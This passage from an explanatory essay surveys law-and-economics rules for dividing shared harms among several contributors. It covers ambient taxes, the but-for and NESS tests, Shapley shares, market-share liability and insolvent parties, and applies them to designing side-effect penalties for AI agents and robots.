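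Designers of AI systems can produce the same effect without any secret agreement. Some train a group of agents to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. If each reward includes a charge for the whole harm, the sum counts the harm once per agent, and the group will be as overcautious as the colluding firms. An even split is correct in this case because the sum then counts the harm exactly once. This too is an inference from the model, but it means that the right choice between a split and a full charge depends on whose reward each agent is maximising.

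### What if the target is wrong?

The excess rule depends on the regulator's estimate of the best total harm. Cooter and Porat imagined five polluters that already cause the best total of 500 when the regulator wrongly sets the target at 400. Each pays 100, for a total of 500. None would cut its pollution further on its own, because the extra abatement would cost it more than it would save. But together they could avoid all 500 in payments by reducing total harm to 400, so an overly strict target makes collusion attractive again.

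If the target is too lenient, polluters pollute up to it, as they would under a lenient standard of care. An error in measuring the total harm has the same effect as an equal error in the target.

Under the rule as Cooter and Porat define it, random measurement errors can weaken a factory's incentive to abate, even if the errors average out to zero and the factory is indifferent to risk. They incorrectly state in their working paper that such errors do no damage. Suppose the measurement is equally likely to be 100 too high or 100 too low. When all five factories abate, the true harm is 500, so each factory pays 100 after a high reading and nothing after a low one, or 50 on average. If one factory stops abating, the harm is 550, and each factory pays 150 or nothing, or 75 on average. Abating therefore saves the factory only 25 on average, which is no more than abating costs.

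Half the incentive disappears because the charge can't fall below zero. A subsidy for readings below the target would restore the incentive, but it would also restore the reward for collusion. Strict total liability has no target, so the charge rises with every unit of harm whether the reading is 400 or 600. A designer with noisy measurements therefore has a reason to charge for the whole harm and deal with participation separately.

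Measurement errors proportional to the harm affect every version of the charge. If the measurements are always 10% too low, each unit of harm that an agent prevents lowers its charge by 10% less than it should.

### Paying for what others did

A full charge can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. In another of Cooter and Porat's examples, two factories each put 150 units of pollution into a river and three put in 100 each, for a total of 600. The target is 500, so all five factories, including the three cleaner ones, owe 100 each.

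Cooter and Porat replied that the factories will meet the target under this rule, so nobody will pay anything. They compared the rule to a harsh penalty that deters so well that courts never have to use it, and acknowledged that philosophers disagree about whether such a threat is fair.

Their reply depends on everyone responding correctly. If one factory makes a mistake, all of them pay. Cooter and Porat saw some benefit in this, because the others would have a strong reason to help the failing one. They also considered a "more sinister" possibility, in which one factory threatens to pollute unless the others do it a favour. They thought such threats would rarely be believable, since the factory would pay the charge too, and didn't consider them a sufficient reason to reject the rule.

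*On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* raises the same concern about real polluters, since someone who spends money to pollute less could still face a larger penalty than before because others have polluted more. With AI agents, nobody loses money when the designer subtracts points, so unfairness to the agent is a weaker objection than unfairness to a firm. There is still a practical problem when the agents work for different users, because one user's careless agent can lower the rewards of other users' agents.

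### How people respond in experiments

Economists have tested these charges mainly in laboratories. As of 2011, no government had used an ambient tax on real polluters (Ammar, Ennasri and Willinger, *Performance of the ambient tax*, 2011).

John Spraggon ran some of the first experiments. In the version described in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon 2007), each person in a group of six chose a number from 0 to 100. Higher numbers earned that person more but represented more pollution. With no charge, each person would do best by choosing 100, for a group total of 600. Under the charge, each person paid 0.3 points for every unit by which the group total exceeded 150, and received 0.3 points for every unit below it. Each person's best choice was then 25, whatever the others did.

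The average total was 158 when participants knew one another's payoffs, 175 when they knew only the size of the group, and 151 when they knew neither. None of these averages differed significantly from 150, although each condition had only three groups. Groups whose members had unequal payoffs did somewhat worse, with averages from 170 to 197.

If all six participants had colluded by choosing 0, each would have received 50 points instead of 13.75 at the target. Someone who then broke the agreement would have gained only 1.25. Even so, the average totals stayed at or above 150, so collusion doesn't seem to have been widespread.

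A group can meet its target even when some members choose wrongly. In *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, Spraggon (2002) tested four group charges. Some brought groups to the target, but none made every individual choose correctly, so people who did choose correctly could still face "hefty fines". In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon classed about 67% of participants as maximising their own payoff, 28% as pursuing some other preference, and about 6% as choosing at random.

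The effect of the charge seems to depend heavily on whether it includes a subsidy. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, studied polluters who also suffered from the pollution. A charge without a subsidy worked well and reliably, but a charge with a subsidy left people worse off than no policy. Ammar and colleagues suspected that the harm to the polluters themselves might explain why these results differed from Spraggon's, so they tested polluters with and without that harm under the same design.

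Their groups of six played ten rounds without a charge and ten with one. Each member chose a number from 0 to 30, and the best total for the group was 120. Without a charge, the totals averaged about 170. With a charge on the excess and no subsidy, they averaged 124 when the pollution harmed outsiders and 129 when it harmed the polluters. The table gives each result as a percentage of the possible improvement over the outcome that theory predicts without a charge.

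| Experiment | Who suffered from the pollution | Subsidy below the target? | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraggon | Outsiders | Yes | 91% |
| Cochard and colleagues | Polluters | Yes | −41% |
| Cochard and colleagues | Polluters | No | 80% |
| Ammar and colleagues | Outsiders | No | 86% |
| Ammar and colleagues | Polluters | No | 84% |

The charge without a subsidy did well in all three tests. The one failure fits the objection about collusion, because the subsidy gives polluters a reason to cut back too far together. But Spraggon's groups also had a subsidy and did well, and his experiment differed from that of Cochard and colleagues in group size, payoffs and number of rounds.

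As in Spraggon's experiments, individuals did worse than their groups. Only 35% of choices were exactly right when the pollution harmed outsiders, and 51% when it harmed the polluters. When such mistakes put a group just 4 units over the target, every member lost 240 points, a tenth of what a person who chose correctly earned before the charge.

Fixed fines have a weaker record. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) tested them on students and on managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers. Participants played in pairs, and each could remove up to three units of pollution. The best outcome was for both to remove two. The regulator paid a subsidy for the pollution removed and fined the pair 34 points, split equally, if they removed fewer than four units in total.

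| Participants | When they faced the shared fine | Rounds in which the pair met the target | Rounds in which both made the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | First | 65% | 25% |
| 21 pairs of students | First | 50% | 35% |
| 16 pairs of students | After another kind of fine | 63% | 59% |

The incentive was very weak, which may explain part of the result. If one player removed two units, the other earned 74 points by also removing two and 72 by removing one. The pair could also get stuck in a second equilibrium, in which each removed one unit and earned 47. When managers missed the best outcome, they removed too much slightly more often than too little, while students mostly removed too little.

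The other kind of fine fell on one randomly chosen player, who paid all 34 points. Alpízar and colleagues concluded that the two fines worked equally well once they allowed for practice. Their formal test is unreliable because the printed totals for one group of students duplicate the other group's. But the percentages for each round support their conclusion. In every round, both players made the best choice in 31% to 38% of pairs, whichever fine the students faced first. Some participants complained privately that the random fine was unfair to someone who had done their part.

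*Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports that neither collective nor random fines led people to the efficient outcome, and that people became more likely to remove too little pollution as they gained experience. A charge that varied with pollution and included a subsidy did better, though people tended to remove slightly too much, and did so more with experience.

Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that fixed fines were more efficient when participants could talk to each other. This makes sense when a fine has several equilibria, because the members can agree to aim for a good one.

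## What if each agent is charged only for harm it is shown to have caused?

A full charge can penalize a careful agent for what careless agents did. The obvious remedy is to charge each agent only for harm it caused. *Causation and Tort Liability* (Shavell, 1996) defines a person's act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. Lawyers call this the but-for test, where "but for" means "without".

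The test has problems in two kinds of cases. In the first, several agents would each have done the same harm alone, so none of them passes the test. In the second, one agent did the harm, but nobody can tell which.

### The but-for test in money terms

When an agent only makes a loss larger, a court applying the test subtracts the loss that would have occurred anyway from the actual loss. Lando and Schweizer write this as the actual harm minus the harm if only this injurer had acted differently, which is the difference charge.

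Courts normally compare a careless act with due care, as in the cricket wall example, rather than with doing nothing. If a penalty contains no standard of care, its designer can compare an agent's act only with doing nothing.

The comparison with due care has a practical advantage because someone who falls slightly short of the standard pays only for the slight extra harm. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, explains that many economic models had wrongly assumed that a careless injurer pays for the whole harm, however small the lapse. Under that assumption, people who fear a court's mistakes have a strong reason to be more careful than the law requires, and the but-for test largely removes that reason.

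Looking back at one accident can also lead a court to blame conduct that didn't raise the risk. In an 1899 case that Ben-Shahar describes, a speeding streetcar reached a point on its route just as a tree fell there. At a lower speed it would have been somewhere else, so the speeding was a but-for cause of the accident. But a tree can fall anywhere along the route, and speeding doesn't make a streetcar more likely to be under it.

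Such coincidences should cancel out for an agent that trains on many runs, though this is an inference. In some runs speed puts the streetcar under the tree. In others it gets the streetcar past in time, which makes the difference charge negative, so the average is about zero. If the designer rounds negative charges up to zero, the coincidences no longer cancel, and the agent learns to avoid speed even though they don't make speed more harmful on average.

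### Two fires

Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each carelessly leaves a campfire burning. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Ferey and Dehez take this example from the restatement. Neither camper passes the but-for test, because the other's fire would have destroyed the lodge anyway, so both difference charges are zero. Yet the lodge would still be standing if both had been careful. Causes like these are called duplicate causes.

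The restatement treats each fire as a cause of the loss, but courts have been less consistent. Lando and Schweizer describe a case in which a shooting victim wearing a defective bulletproof vest had two wounds, either of which would have been fatal. A sound vest would have stopped only one of the bullets, but the victim's family still won an appeal against the maker. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company had leased out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court held that the company was not a cause of the injury, although the brakes would presumably have failed if the driver had used them.

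The case for charging Rosaria depends on whether the other cause was also someone's carelessness. If lightning would have burned the lodge down anyway, putting out her fire would have saved nothing, so charging her would not prevent any harm. If the other cause was Vincenzo's carelessness, letting them both off would remove a reason for each to be careful. Lando and Schweizer recommend liability when the other cause was negligent. An early decision on merging fires made the same distinction, but later courts have often held people liable even when the other cause was innocent.

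With more than two people, the test can fail even when nobody could have caused the harm alone. In another of the restatement's examples, Able, Baker and Charlie each lean carelessly on Paul's car at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so each can say that the car would have fallen without him. Ferey and Dehez also quote an asbestos example from the legal scholar Michael Green. Suppose 100 units of exposure are enough to give a worker cancer, and 21 companies each supplied 5 units. Each company can point out that the other 20 supplied 100.

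Robots can produce the same pattern. Suppose any two robots are enough to block a corridor, and a blockage counts as 10 points of harm. If two robots are inside, the difference charge is 10 points each. If a third enters, the charge falls to zero for all three, because the corridor would stay blocked if any one of them left.

### A hundred fish

Lando and Schweizer used the example of a river to study how duplicate causes affect behaviour. Two firms, A and B, can each pollute it, and each dead fish counts as a loss of 1.

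| | B pollutes | B doesn't pollute |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | 100 dead fish | 70 dead fish |
| A doesn't pollute | 70 dead fish | 0 dead fish |

Each firm can prevent its own pollution at a cost of 49. It is best for both to do so, because the total cost is then 98, compared with 100 if both pollute and 119 if only one does.

Suppose both firms pollute. Without A's pollution, 70 fish would still have died, so A is liable for only 30. Stopping would cost A 49, so it keeps polluting. The same is true for B, so it is an equilibrium for both to pollute. It is also an equilibrium for neither to pollute, because a firm that started polluting alone would owe 70 to save 49.

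Shavell's *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* (1980) found that an equilibrium in which everyone takes due care always exists under the but-for test, even with duplicate causes. Many economists concluded that the test needed no exception for such causes. Courts did impose liability in these cases, however, and Richard Wright argued in 1985 that a theory giving them no reason to do so had failed.

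Lando and Schweizer's proofs reconcile the two positions. Shavell was right that an efficient equilibrium exists, but an inefficient one can exist beside it, and courts can remove the inefficient one by holding both parties liable. Lando and Schweizer overstate their case when they conclude that there may be no efficient equilibrium, since their own first proof confirms Shavell's result.

Dillbary argues that the but-for test can handle duplicate causes without any change. If each firm pollutes only because the other does, then A's pollution is a but-for cause of B's, and so of all the harm. Lando and Schweizer reply that firms acting at the same time can't respond to each other's choices and can only guess what they will be. Their reply seems right for agents that act simultaneously, but Dillbary's argument is stronger when one agent sees what another has done and copies it.

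### Which equilibrium would the agents reach?

The firms would prefer the bad equilibrium, where each pays 30 instead of 49, but polluting is slightly riskier. A firm that thinks the other is equally likely to pollute or stop expects to pay 50 if it pollutes, the average of 30 and 70, compared with a certain 49 if it stops.

Lando and Schweizer cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues on games with this structure. In the first round, most people chose the act that corresponds to polluting. They shifted towards the one that corresponds to taking care only as they repeated the game. This suggests that the bad outcome can occur in practice, though perhaps not for long. An agent that learns by trial and error may be slower to leave it, because its reward falls by 19 whenever it tries not polluting while the other agent pollutes.

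The problem is less serious for rare accidents. If two careless drivers each have a small, independent chance of hitting the same wall, they will almost never both hit it at once, so one driver alone nearly always causes any damage. Lando and Schweizer think their model fits steady nuisances such as pollution better. Many side effects are also steady. For example, a robot obstructs a corridor every time it parks there.

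### When do separate charges fall short?

Lando and Schweizer give a general condition for two injurers who each choose how much of a harmful activity to do. It compares the sum of the harm that each injurer's carelessness added, given what the other did, with the total harm beyond what would have occurred if both had taken due care. If the sum is smaller, the but-for test can allow a bad equilibrium, but if it is at least as large, the compensation principle rules one out.

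| Case | Added by A | Added by B | Sum | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River with fish | 30 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Two firms' emissions, 15 and 25 units | 375 | 975 | 1,350 | 1,200 |

In the emissions case, each firm's pollution makes the other's worse, so the charges add up to more than the total harm. In the river case, the first polluter has already killed most of the fish that the second would have killed, so the charges fall short. Economists call the first kind of harm supermodular and the second submodular.

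A shortfall doesn't always lead to a bad equilibrium. In the river example, if prevention cost less than 30, each firm would stop polluting whatever the other did. If it cost more than 50, preventing all the pollution would cost more than the fish were worth. The but-for test fails only when the cost is between 30 and 50. But a designer who doesn't know the agents' costs can't rule out a bad equilibrium when the charges fall short.

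The same surroundings can lead to overcharging or undercharging, depending on how many agents are present. With two robots in the corridor, the difference charges add up to 20 for a harm of 10, but with three they add up to zero. Testing the penalty on only two robots would therefore not reveal that it disappears with three.

### A wider test of causation

Wright developed a test that does identify duplicate causes. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of acts that would have been enough to produce the harm, but not without this act. Rosaria's fire forms such a group by itself. Able's and Baker's pushes form another, and Able's push was necessary to that pair even though Charlie was also pushing.

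The NESS test identifies which agents caused a harm but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Ferey and Dehez imagine a salmon pond in which 75 units of a chemical are lethal. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. Only the first firm is a cause under the but-for test, because the pond would have held a harmless 60 units without it but a lethal 80 without either of the others. All three firms are causes under the NESS test. The Shapley share, which averages the harm an agent adds across every order in which the agents could act, gives the first firm two-thirds of the loss and each of the others a sixth.

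Suppose that in the river example, only A's waste can reach 30 of the fish, only B's can reach another 30, and both can reach the remaining 40. Under the but-for test, nobody pays for those 40. Under the NESS test, each firm is a cause of all 70 deaths within its reach. If the owner can collect only once for each fish and the firms share the 40 equally, each firm pays 30 + 20 = 50. The Shapley share is also 50, the average of the 70 fish a firm would kill alone and the 30 it adds to the other's damage.

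A firm that spends 49 to stop polluting avoids a charge of 50, so mutual pollution is no longer an equilibrium. Lando and Schweizer prove that the NESS test, like the Shapley share, satisfies the compensation principle for any number of agents who act at the same time.

The two methods can still give opposite results. In the earlier example, a nurse saved a patient by forgetting to give a wrongly prescribed drug. Under the NESS test, the nurse is liable for all of the patient's setback and the doctor for none, because only the nurse's lapse was needed to produce it. Under the Shapley share with no negative charges, the doctor is liable for all of it. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley share, partly because it accounts for the death the nurse prevented. A designer who wants to discourage the more dangerous mistake has the same reason to prefer it.

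### Why a full charge doesn't solve the problem

Charging each firm for all 100 fish would not settle the matter, even though 100 is far more than 49. If A stops while B continues, 70 fish still die and A still pays for them, so stopping reduces A's charge by only 30. This calculation is an inference from the river figures. In a footnote, Lando and Schweizer say only that an inefficient equilibrium also exists under strict liability, without showing it.

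The table shows what A bears in total, including the 49 for prevention, when B pollutes.

| Charge | If A pollutes too | If A stops | Does A stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference charge | 30 | 49 | No |
| Full charge on both firms | 100 | 119 | No |
| Equal split between both firms | 50 | 84 | No |
| Shapley share | 50 | 49 | Yes |
| Full charge on polluters only | 100 | 49 | Yes |

The full charge and the difference charge give an agent the same reason to change its behaviour if it keeps paying the full charge after it stops. As with the five factories, the part of the bill that comes from others doesn't affect the agent's decision.

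The three robots in the corridor are a more extreme case, because neither charge rewards the first one to leave. Each loses 10 points under a full charge, and a robot that leaves alone still loses 10. Raising the harm to 1,000 points wouldn't help, because leaving alone still wouldn't reduce the robot's loss. Once one robot has left for some other reason, either of the remaining two can clear the corridor by leaving and avoid the full charge.

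A full charge does have one advantage over the difference charge here. Stopping together costs each firm 49 under either charge. Polluting together costs each firm 100 under the full charge but only 30 under the difference charge, so both firms gain by stopping together only under the full charge. Agents that can make agreements, or that one planner controls, would therefore leave the bad equilibrium under a full charge but might stay in it under a difference charge.

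When agents decide separately, the remedy is to stop charging an agent once it has done its part. A designer can do this with either a full charge or a Shapley share, but only by seeing which agents are polluting, since measuring the total number of dead fish is not enough.

The best formula depends on whether the agents' harms reinforce or duplicate one another. Without a standard of care, the Shapley share led the two landfill firms to dump too much, which a difference charge or a full charge would have prevented. In the river case, the Shapley share works and the other two charges can fail.

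### Two hunters and one pellet

Sometimes only one agent caused the harm and nobody can tell which, unlike with duplicate causes, where everyone knows what each agent did. The classic example is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), decided by the Supreme Court of California. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions, Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up between them, both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and that pellet came from one of the two guns, but nobody could tell which.

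Under the usual rules, Summers had to prove which man's shot injured him, and he couldn't. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, making each liable for all the damage unless he could show that he hadn't caused it. The court reasoned that both had been negligent and that together they had put Summers in this position. If one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other. It also thought that defendants are usually better placed to produce evidence. The court left the two hunters to divide the cost between themselves.

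The rule gives the people who have the evidence a reason to produce it. Ben-Shahar describes a more general proposal by the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, who would charge whoever created the uncertainty or could most easily have prevented it. A designer could similarly penalise robots that fail to keep a usable record of their movements. That would help only if the robots can affect the quality of the record. Otherwise, the designer would be penalising them for its own choice of sensors.

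### Market shares and thresholds

Shifting the burden of proof is harder to justify when there are many possible culprits. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued the makers of DES, a drug that many companies had sold. Ben-Shahar explains that the Supreme Court of California made each manufacturer liable for a fraction of every victim's harm, in proportion to its market share. This is a form of proportional liability, in which a defendant pays the amount of the harm multiplied by the probability that it was the cause.

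The traditional alternative is a threshold rule, under which a defendant pays for all the harm if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%, and otherwise pays nothing. Shavell (1985) showed in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* that such a rule can distort behaviour. Suppose a drug causes 100 injuries of $1,000 each, and three companies sold 40%, 35% and 25% of it. No company reaches 50%, so none pays or has any reason to make the drug safer. If one company had sold 60%, it would pay $100,000 although it caused only about $60,000 of harm, and it might stop selling a worthwhile product.

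Under proportional liability, the company with 40% of sales pays $400 for each of the 100 injuries. The total is $40,000, which equals the harm it caused. The amount it pays towards the 60 injuries that other companies caused offsets its underpayment for the 40 it caused itself.

The legal scholar David Kaye defended the threshold by arguing that it produces the smallest average error. Suppose a defendant is 40% likely to have caused a $100 loss. Under the threshold, the defendant pays nothing, which is $100 too little in 40% of cases, for an average error of $40. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays $40, which is $60 too little in 40% of cases and $40 too much in the other 60%, for an average error of $48.

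Kaye's arithmetic is right, but it measures how far each payment is from the correct one, while Shavell measured how the payments affect behaviour. A side-effect penalty is meant to affect behaviour, so Shavell's measure is the relevant one for a designer. The other arguments for a threshold concern the cost of lawsuits. Under proportional liability, more victims can sue, they can sue more defendants, and courts must estimate exact probabilities. Of these problems, a designer would face only the need to estimate probabilities.

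Stremitzer and Tabbach, however, report evidence that courts often award full damages once a victim proves that the injurer's negligence raised the probability of harm by any amount.

### A share of what?

Market share is a convenient proxy for the probability of causation, but the two can differ. Suppose two companies have equal sales and each causes $100,000 of harm. One then makes its product twice as safe, reducing total harm from $200,000 to $150,000.

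| Basis of the share | Safer company paid before | Safer company pays now | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Probability of causation | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The improvement prevented $50,000 of harm, but if courts divide liability by sales, the company saves only half of that amount and its competitor saves the other half. Ben-Shahar notes that several economists have raised this objection to market-share liability. The incentive is weak for the same reason it is under an equal split. Dividing the blame for a broken crate by the number of trips each robot made would likewise give a robot too little credit for driving more carefully.

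van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, worked out when shares based on risk give the right incentive. They always do so when the risks add up, meaning that each careless act raises the probability of harm by the same amount whatever the others do. If A adds pA to the probability of harm, B adds pB, and natural causes account for p0, then A should pay this fraction of any harm that occurs:

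pA ÷ (p0 + pA + pB)

The harm occurs with probability p0 + pA + pB, so A's expected payment is pA times the harm, which equals the expected harm that A added.

van Velthoven and van Wijck applied the formula to *Fairchild*, a British case of 2002. Two employers had carelessly exposed a man to asbestos, and he died of mesothelioma, a cancer that a single fibre may be enough to cause. The risk rises in proportion to exposure, so the risks from the two employers add up. If he had worked for one employer for 10 years and for the other for 20, with equal exposure each year, their shares would be one-third and two-thirds. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, instead let his widow recover the full amount from either employer and left them to settle the division.

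### When the risks don't add up

van Velthoven and van Wijck illustrate the other case with figures from Miceli and Segerson. An accident does harm of 750. Its probability is 8% if one party is active and 20% if both are. Each party therefore adds 12 percentage points when the other is already active, and should pay 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, of any harm. The shares add up to 120%, so a third party, such as the state, has to collect the extra 20%. When the risks partly duplicate each other, the shares add up to less than 100%, and the third party has to make up what the victim is still owed. A designer who simply subtracts points needs no third party.

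Shares of this kind are difference charges applied to risk, and they have the same weakness. van Velthoven and van Wijck found that an efficient equilibrium always exists when the parties act independently and at the same time, and that it is the only equilibrium in eight of the nine combinations of costs and benefits they considered. In the ninth, there can also be an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose activity is worth 85 to A and 65 to B. Either one alone would face an expected charge of 8% of 750, or 60, so it would go ahead. If the other is already active, the expected charge is 12% of 750, or 90, so neither would join. The best outcome is for A alone to be active, for a net value of 25, but B alone being active, for a net value of only 5, is also an equilibrium.

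Charging each robot only for the risk it adds when it enters an area can also let in a robot that would be better kept out. Suppose the expected charges are 60 for the first robot and 90 for the second, which add up to the expected harm of 150. If entering is worth 65 to the first robot and 200 to the second, both enter, and their combined value is 265 − 150 = 115. If only the second had entered, the expected harm would have been 60 and the value 200 − 60 = 140. To keep the first robot out, the designer would have to charge it 90, which includes the extra danger it creates for a robot that hasn't yet arrived.

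## Who carries the share of someone who cannot be charged?

Every method of dividing a harm gives each contributor a share, but some contributors never pay theirs. A person at fault may be bankrupt or impossible to find, or the law may forbid the victim from suing them, as spousal immunity once did between husbands and wives. The victim then either goes without that part of the compensation or collects it from the other people at fault.

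### A bankrupt doctor

Corma and Victor Miner sued a California hospital and two doctors for negligence. The jury found the Miners blameless and awarded them $1.5 million. It put 10% of the fault on the hospital, 40% on Dr. Louis Lurie and 50% on Dr. Robert Schlossman, who then filed for bankruptcy. The hospital paid $500,000 and Lurie paid $1 million, and they disagreed about how to divide Schlossman's $750,000 share.

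In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (Staniforth, 1983), the appeal court held that the hospital and Lurie should divide the loss as if Schlossman had never taken part. Their fault was in a ratio of 10 to 40, so the hospital had to bear 20% of the whole loss and Lurie 80%, and Lurie owed the hospital $200,000. Lurie had argued that the two should split Schlossman's share equally.

| Who bears Schlossman's $750,000 | Miners recover | Hospital pays | Lurie pays |
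|---|---|---|---|
| The Miners (several liability) | $750,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Hospital and Lurie, equally | $1,500,000 | $525,000 | $975,000 |
| Hospital and Lurie, in proportion to fault | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

Reallocation in proportion to fault doubles what each of them pays. An equal split would have multiplied the hospital's bill by three and a half and raised Lurie's by about 60%, even though Lurie's share of the fault was four times the hospital's. A few months later, in *Lyly & Sons Trucking Co. v. State of California*, another California court followed this decision. It reasoned that joint and several liability does not require one wrongdoer to bear the missing share alone when the wrongdoers divide the damages among themselves.

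Some scholars wanted a victim who was partly at fault to bear part of the missing share too. If the Miners had been 10% at fault and Lurie only 30%, the Miners and the hospital would each have borne $150,000 of Schlossman's share and Lurie $450,000. Staniforth rejected this view in a footnote, but the American Law Institute later adopted it in Track C.

California has since moved part of the burden back to victims. *Espinoza v. MacHonga* explains that under Proposition 51, a ballot measure, each defendant now owes only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If $500,000 of the Miners' award had been for pain and suffering, they would have lost $250,000, and the hospital's payment would have fallen to $250,000.

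Even full joint and several liability protects victims less than people usually assume. Kornhauser and Revesz imagined a victim with a loss of $100 and an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two equally blameworthy defendants. If both can pay, the victim expects to recover $75, because winning against either one is enough to recover the full loss. If one has only $40, the victim expects $60. The poorer defendant's expected payment falls by $17.50. The victim bears $15 of that and the other defendant bears $2.50, because a victim who wins only against the poorer defendant cannot collect the rest from the other.

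### Why an employer takes on an employee's share

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a jury finds a surgeon 70% at fault for an injury and a nurse employed by the hospital 30% at fault, the hospital owes the nurse's whole 30%.

California kept this rule when it limited joint and several liability. A page by the law firm Moseley Collins, *Sacramento Family Seeks Damages For Medical Malpractice, Part 9 of 10*, cites a 1992 decision that an employer whose liability is purely vicarious is not a separate wrongdoer, so it has no percentage of fault separate from the employee's. The same reasoning applies to a car owner who lends the car to a careless driver.

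One reason for the rule is that few employees could pay for a serious injury, so the employer acts as their insurer. Kornhauser lists insurance among the general reasons for joint liability. Another is that the employer controls its staff by choosing, training and supervising them. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* applies this idea to building sites. Economists generally favour joint and several liability when one party can monitor the others, as a main contractor can monitor subcontractors, and proportionate shares when the parties act independently.

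An AI system is another contributor that cannot pay, because the law does not treat it as a person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors often moved the system's share of the blame to its user or to the victim.

### When one firm has nothing to lose

A party that cannot pay also has less reason to be careful, and its carelessness can make other parties less careful too. Kornhauser and Revesz showed this with their two landfill firms under strict liability. Row has no assets to pay damages, while Column has a fixed amount.

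In this example, a firm that dumps x units still gains 50x − ½x², but the damage is now one-third of the square of the total dumped. Row never pays anything, so it dumps 50 units, where another unit would add nothing to its gain.

Suppose first that Column can pay any bill. Under joint and several liability, it owes the whole damage because Row can't contribute. When Column dumps x units, another unit is worth 50 − x to it and adds ⅔ × (50 + x) to its bill. The two amounts are equal at 10 units, so Column dumps 10, which is also the best level for the two firms together, given what Row is doing. Under several liability, Column owes only its proportional share, ⅓ × x × (50 + x), and dumps 20 units.

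Now suppose Column has assets of only 1,500. Assume too that it already has waste in the ground, so it can't escape liability by closing.

| Rule | Column dumps | Gain | Bill | Column actually pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 10 | 450 | 1,200 | 1,200 | −750 |
| Joint and several | 50 | 1,250 | 3,333 | 1,500 | −250 |
| Several | 20 | 800 | 467 | 467 | 333 |
| Several | 50 | 1,250 | 1,667 | 1,500 | −250 |

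Under joint and several liability, Column does better by dumping 50 units and going bankrupt. If it held back, most of its assets would still go to pay for damage that Row has made much worse. It would have only 300 left to protect, and it can gain an extra 800 by dumping freely. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because Row's insolvency leads Column to act as if it were insolvent too. Under several liability, Column would owe less if it held back, so it would have enough assets left to be worth protecting.

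Repeating the calculation for other levels of assets gives three ranges.

| Column's assets | Joint and several: Column dumps | Combined benefit minus damage | Several: Column dumps | Combined benefit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 917 | 50 | −833 | 50 | −833 |
| 917 to 2,000 | 50 | −833 | 20 | 417 |
| Above 2,000 | 10 | 500 | 20 | 417 |

Joint and several liability does better when Column's wealth is in the top range, because Column then takes all the damage into account. Several liability does better in the middle range, because Column would rather pay the amount it requires than lose everything. With these numbers, choosing joint and several liability gains 83 in the top range and loses 1,250 in the middle range, though other numbers would give a different balance.

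Kornhauser and Revesz report that under negligence, too, neither rule is always better. The domino effect occurs only if one firm's ability to pay depends on the other's behaviour. If firms go bankrupt for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in the price of what they sell, one firm's insolvency doesn't make the other insolvent.

### What happened when states changed the rule

American states limited joint and several liability at different times, so economists can compare outcomes before and after. In *First Do No Harm?* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Currie and MacLeod used a 10% sample of birth records from 1989 to 2001. They counted a state as reformed if a defendant had to be at least 50% responsible before owing the whole loss. They compared births within the same counties over time and adjusted for mothers' characteristics, national changes and each state's own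 trend.

After a reform, caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 13%. Complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby lying feet first, did not change, so it is unlikely that these declines happened because mothers were healthier. The reforms had no measurable effect on babies' health scores at birth.

Currie and MacLeod think the old rule weakened the link between doctors' own mistakes and their liability. A patient could collect from the hospital for a doctor's error, and a doctor could be liable for a nurse's. Reform tied liability more closely to each person's own conduct. The timing fits this account. Preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down a reform, and cases from that year would be judged under the restored rule.

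The result for caesareans is doubtful. *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?* (2017) found that such results depend on an assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. For the other 98.4% of births, it found no statistically significant effect of tort reforms on caesareans. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018), in *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform*, also question whether fear of lawsuits discourages caesareans. In the period they studied, 31% of malpractice claims were about a caesarean that was done too late or not at all, and 3% were about an unnecessary one.

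The result for complications has more support. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research, Iizuka also found fewer preventable complications after this reform, using hospital records from 1994 to 2007. But it isn't clear that the reform increased doctors' liability. Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, found that limits on joint and several liability reduced the number of malpractice payments. Currie and MacLeod had allowed for this, arguing that patients might sue less often but would more often sue the doctor who was most responsible, which would do more damage to that doctor's reputation.

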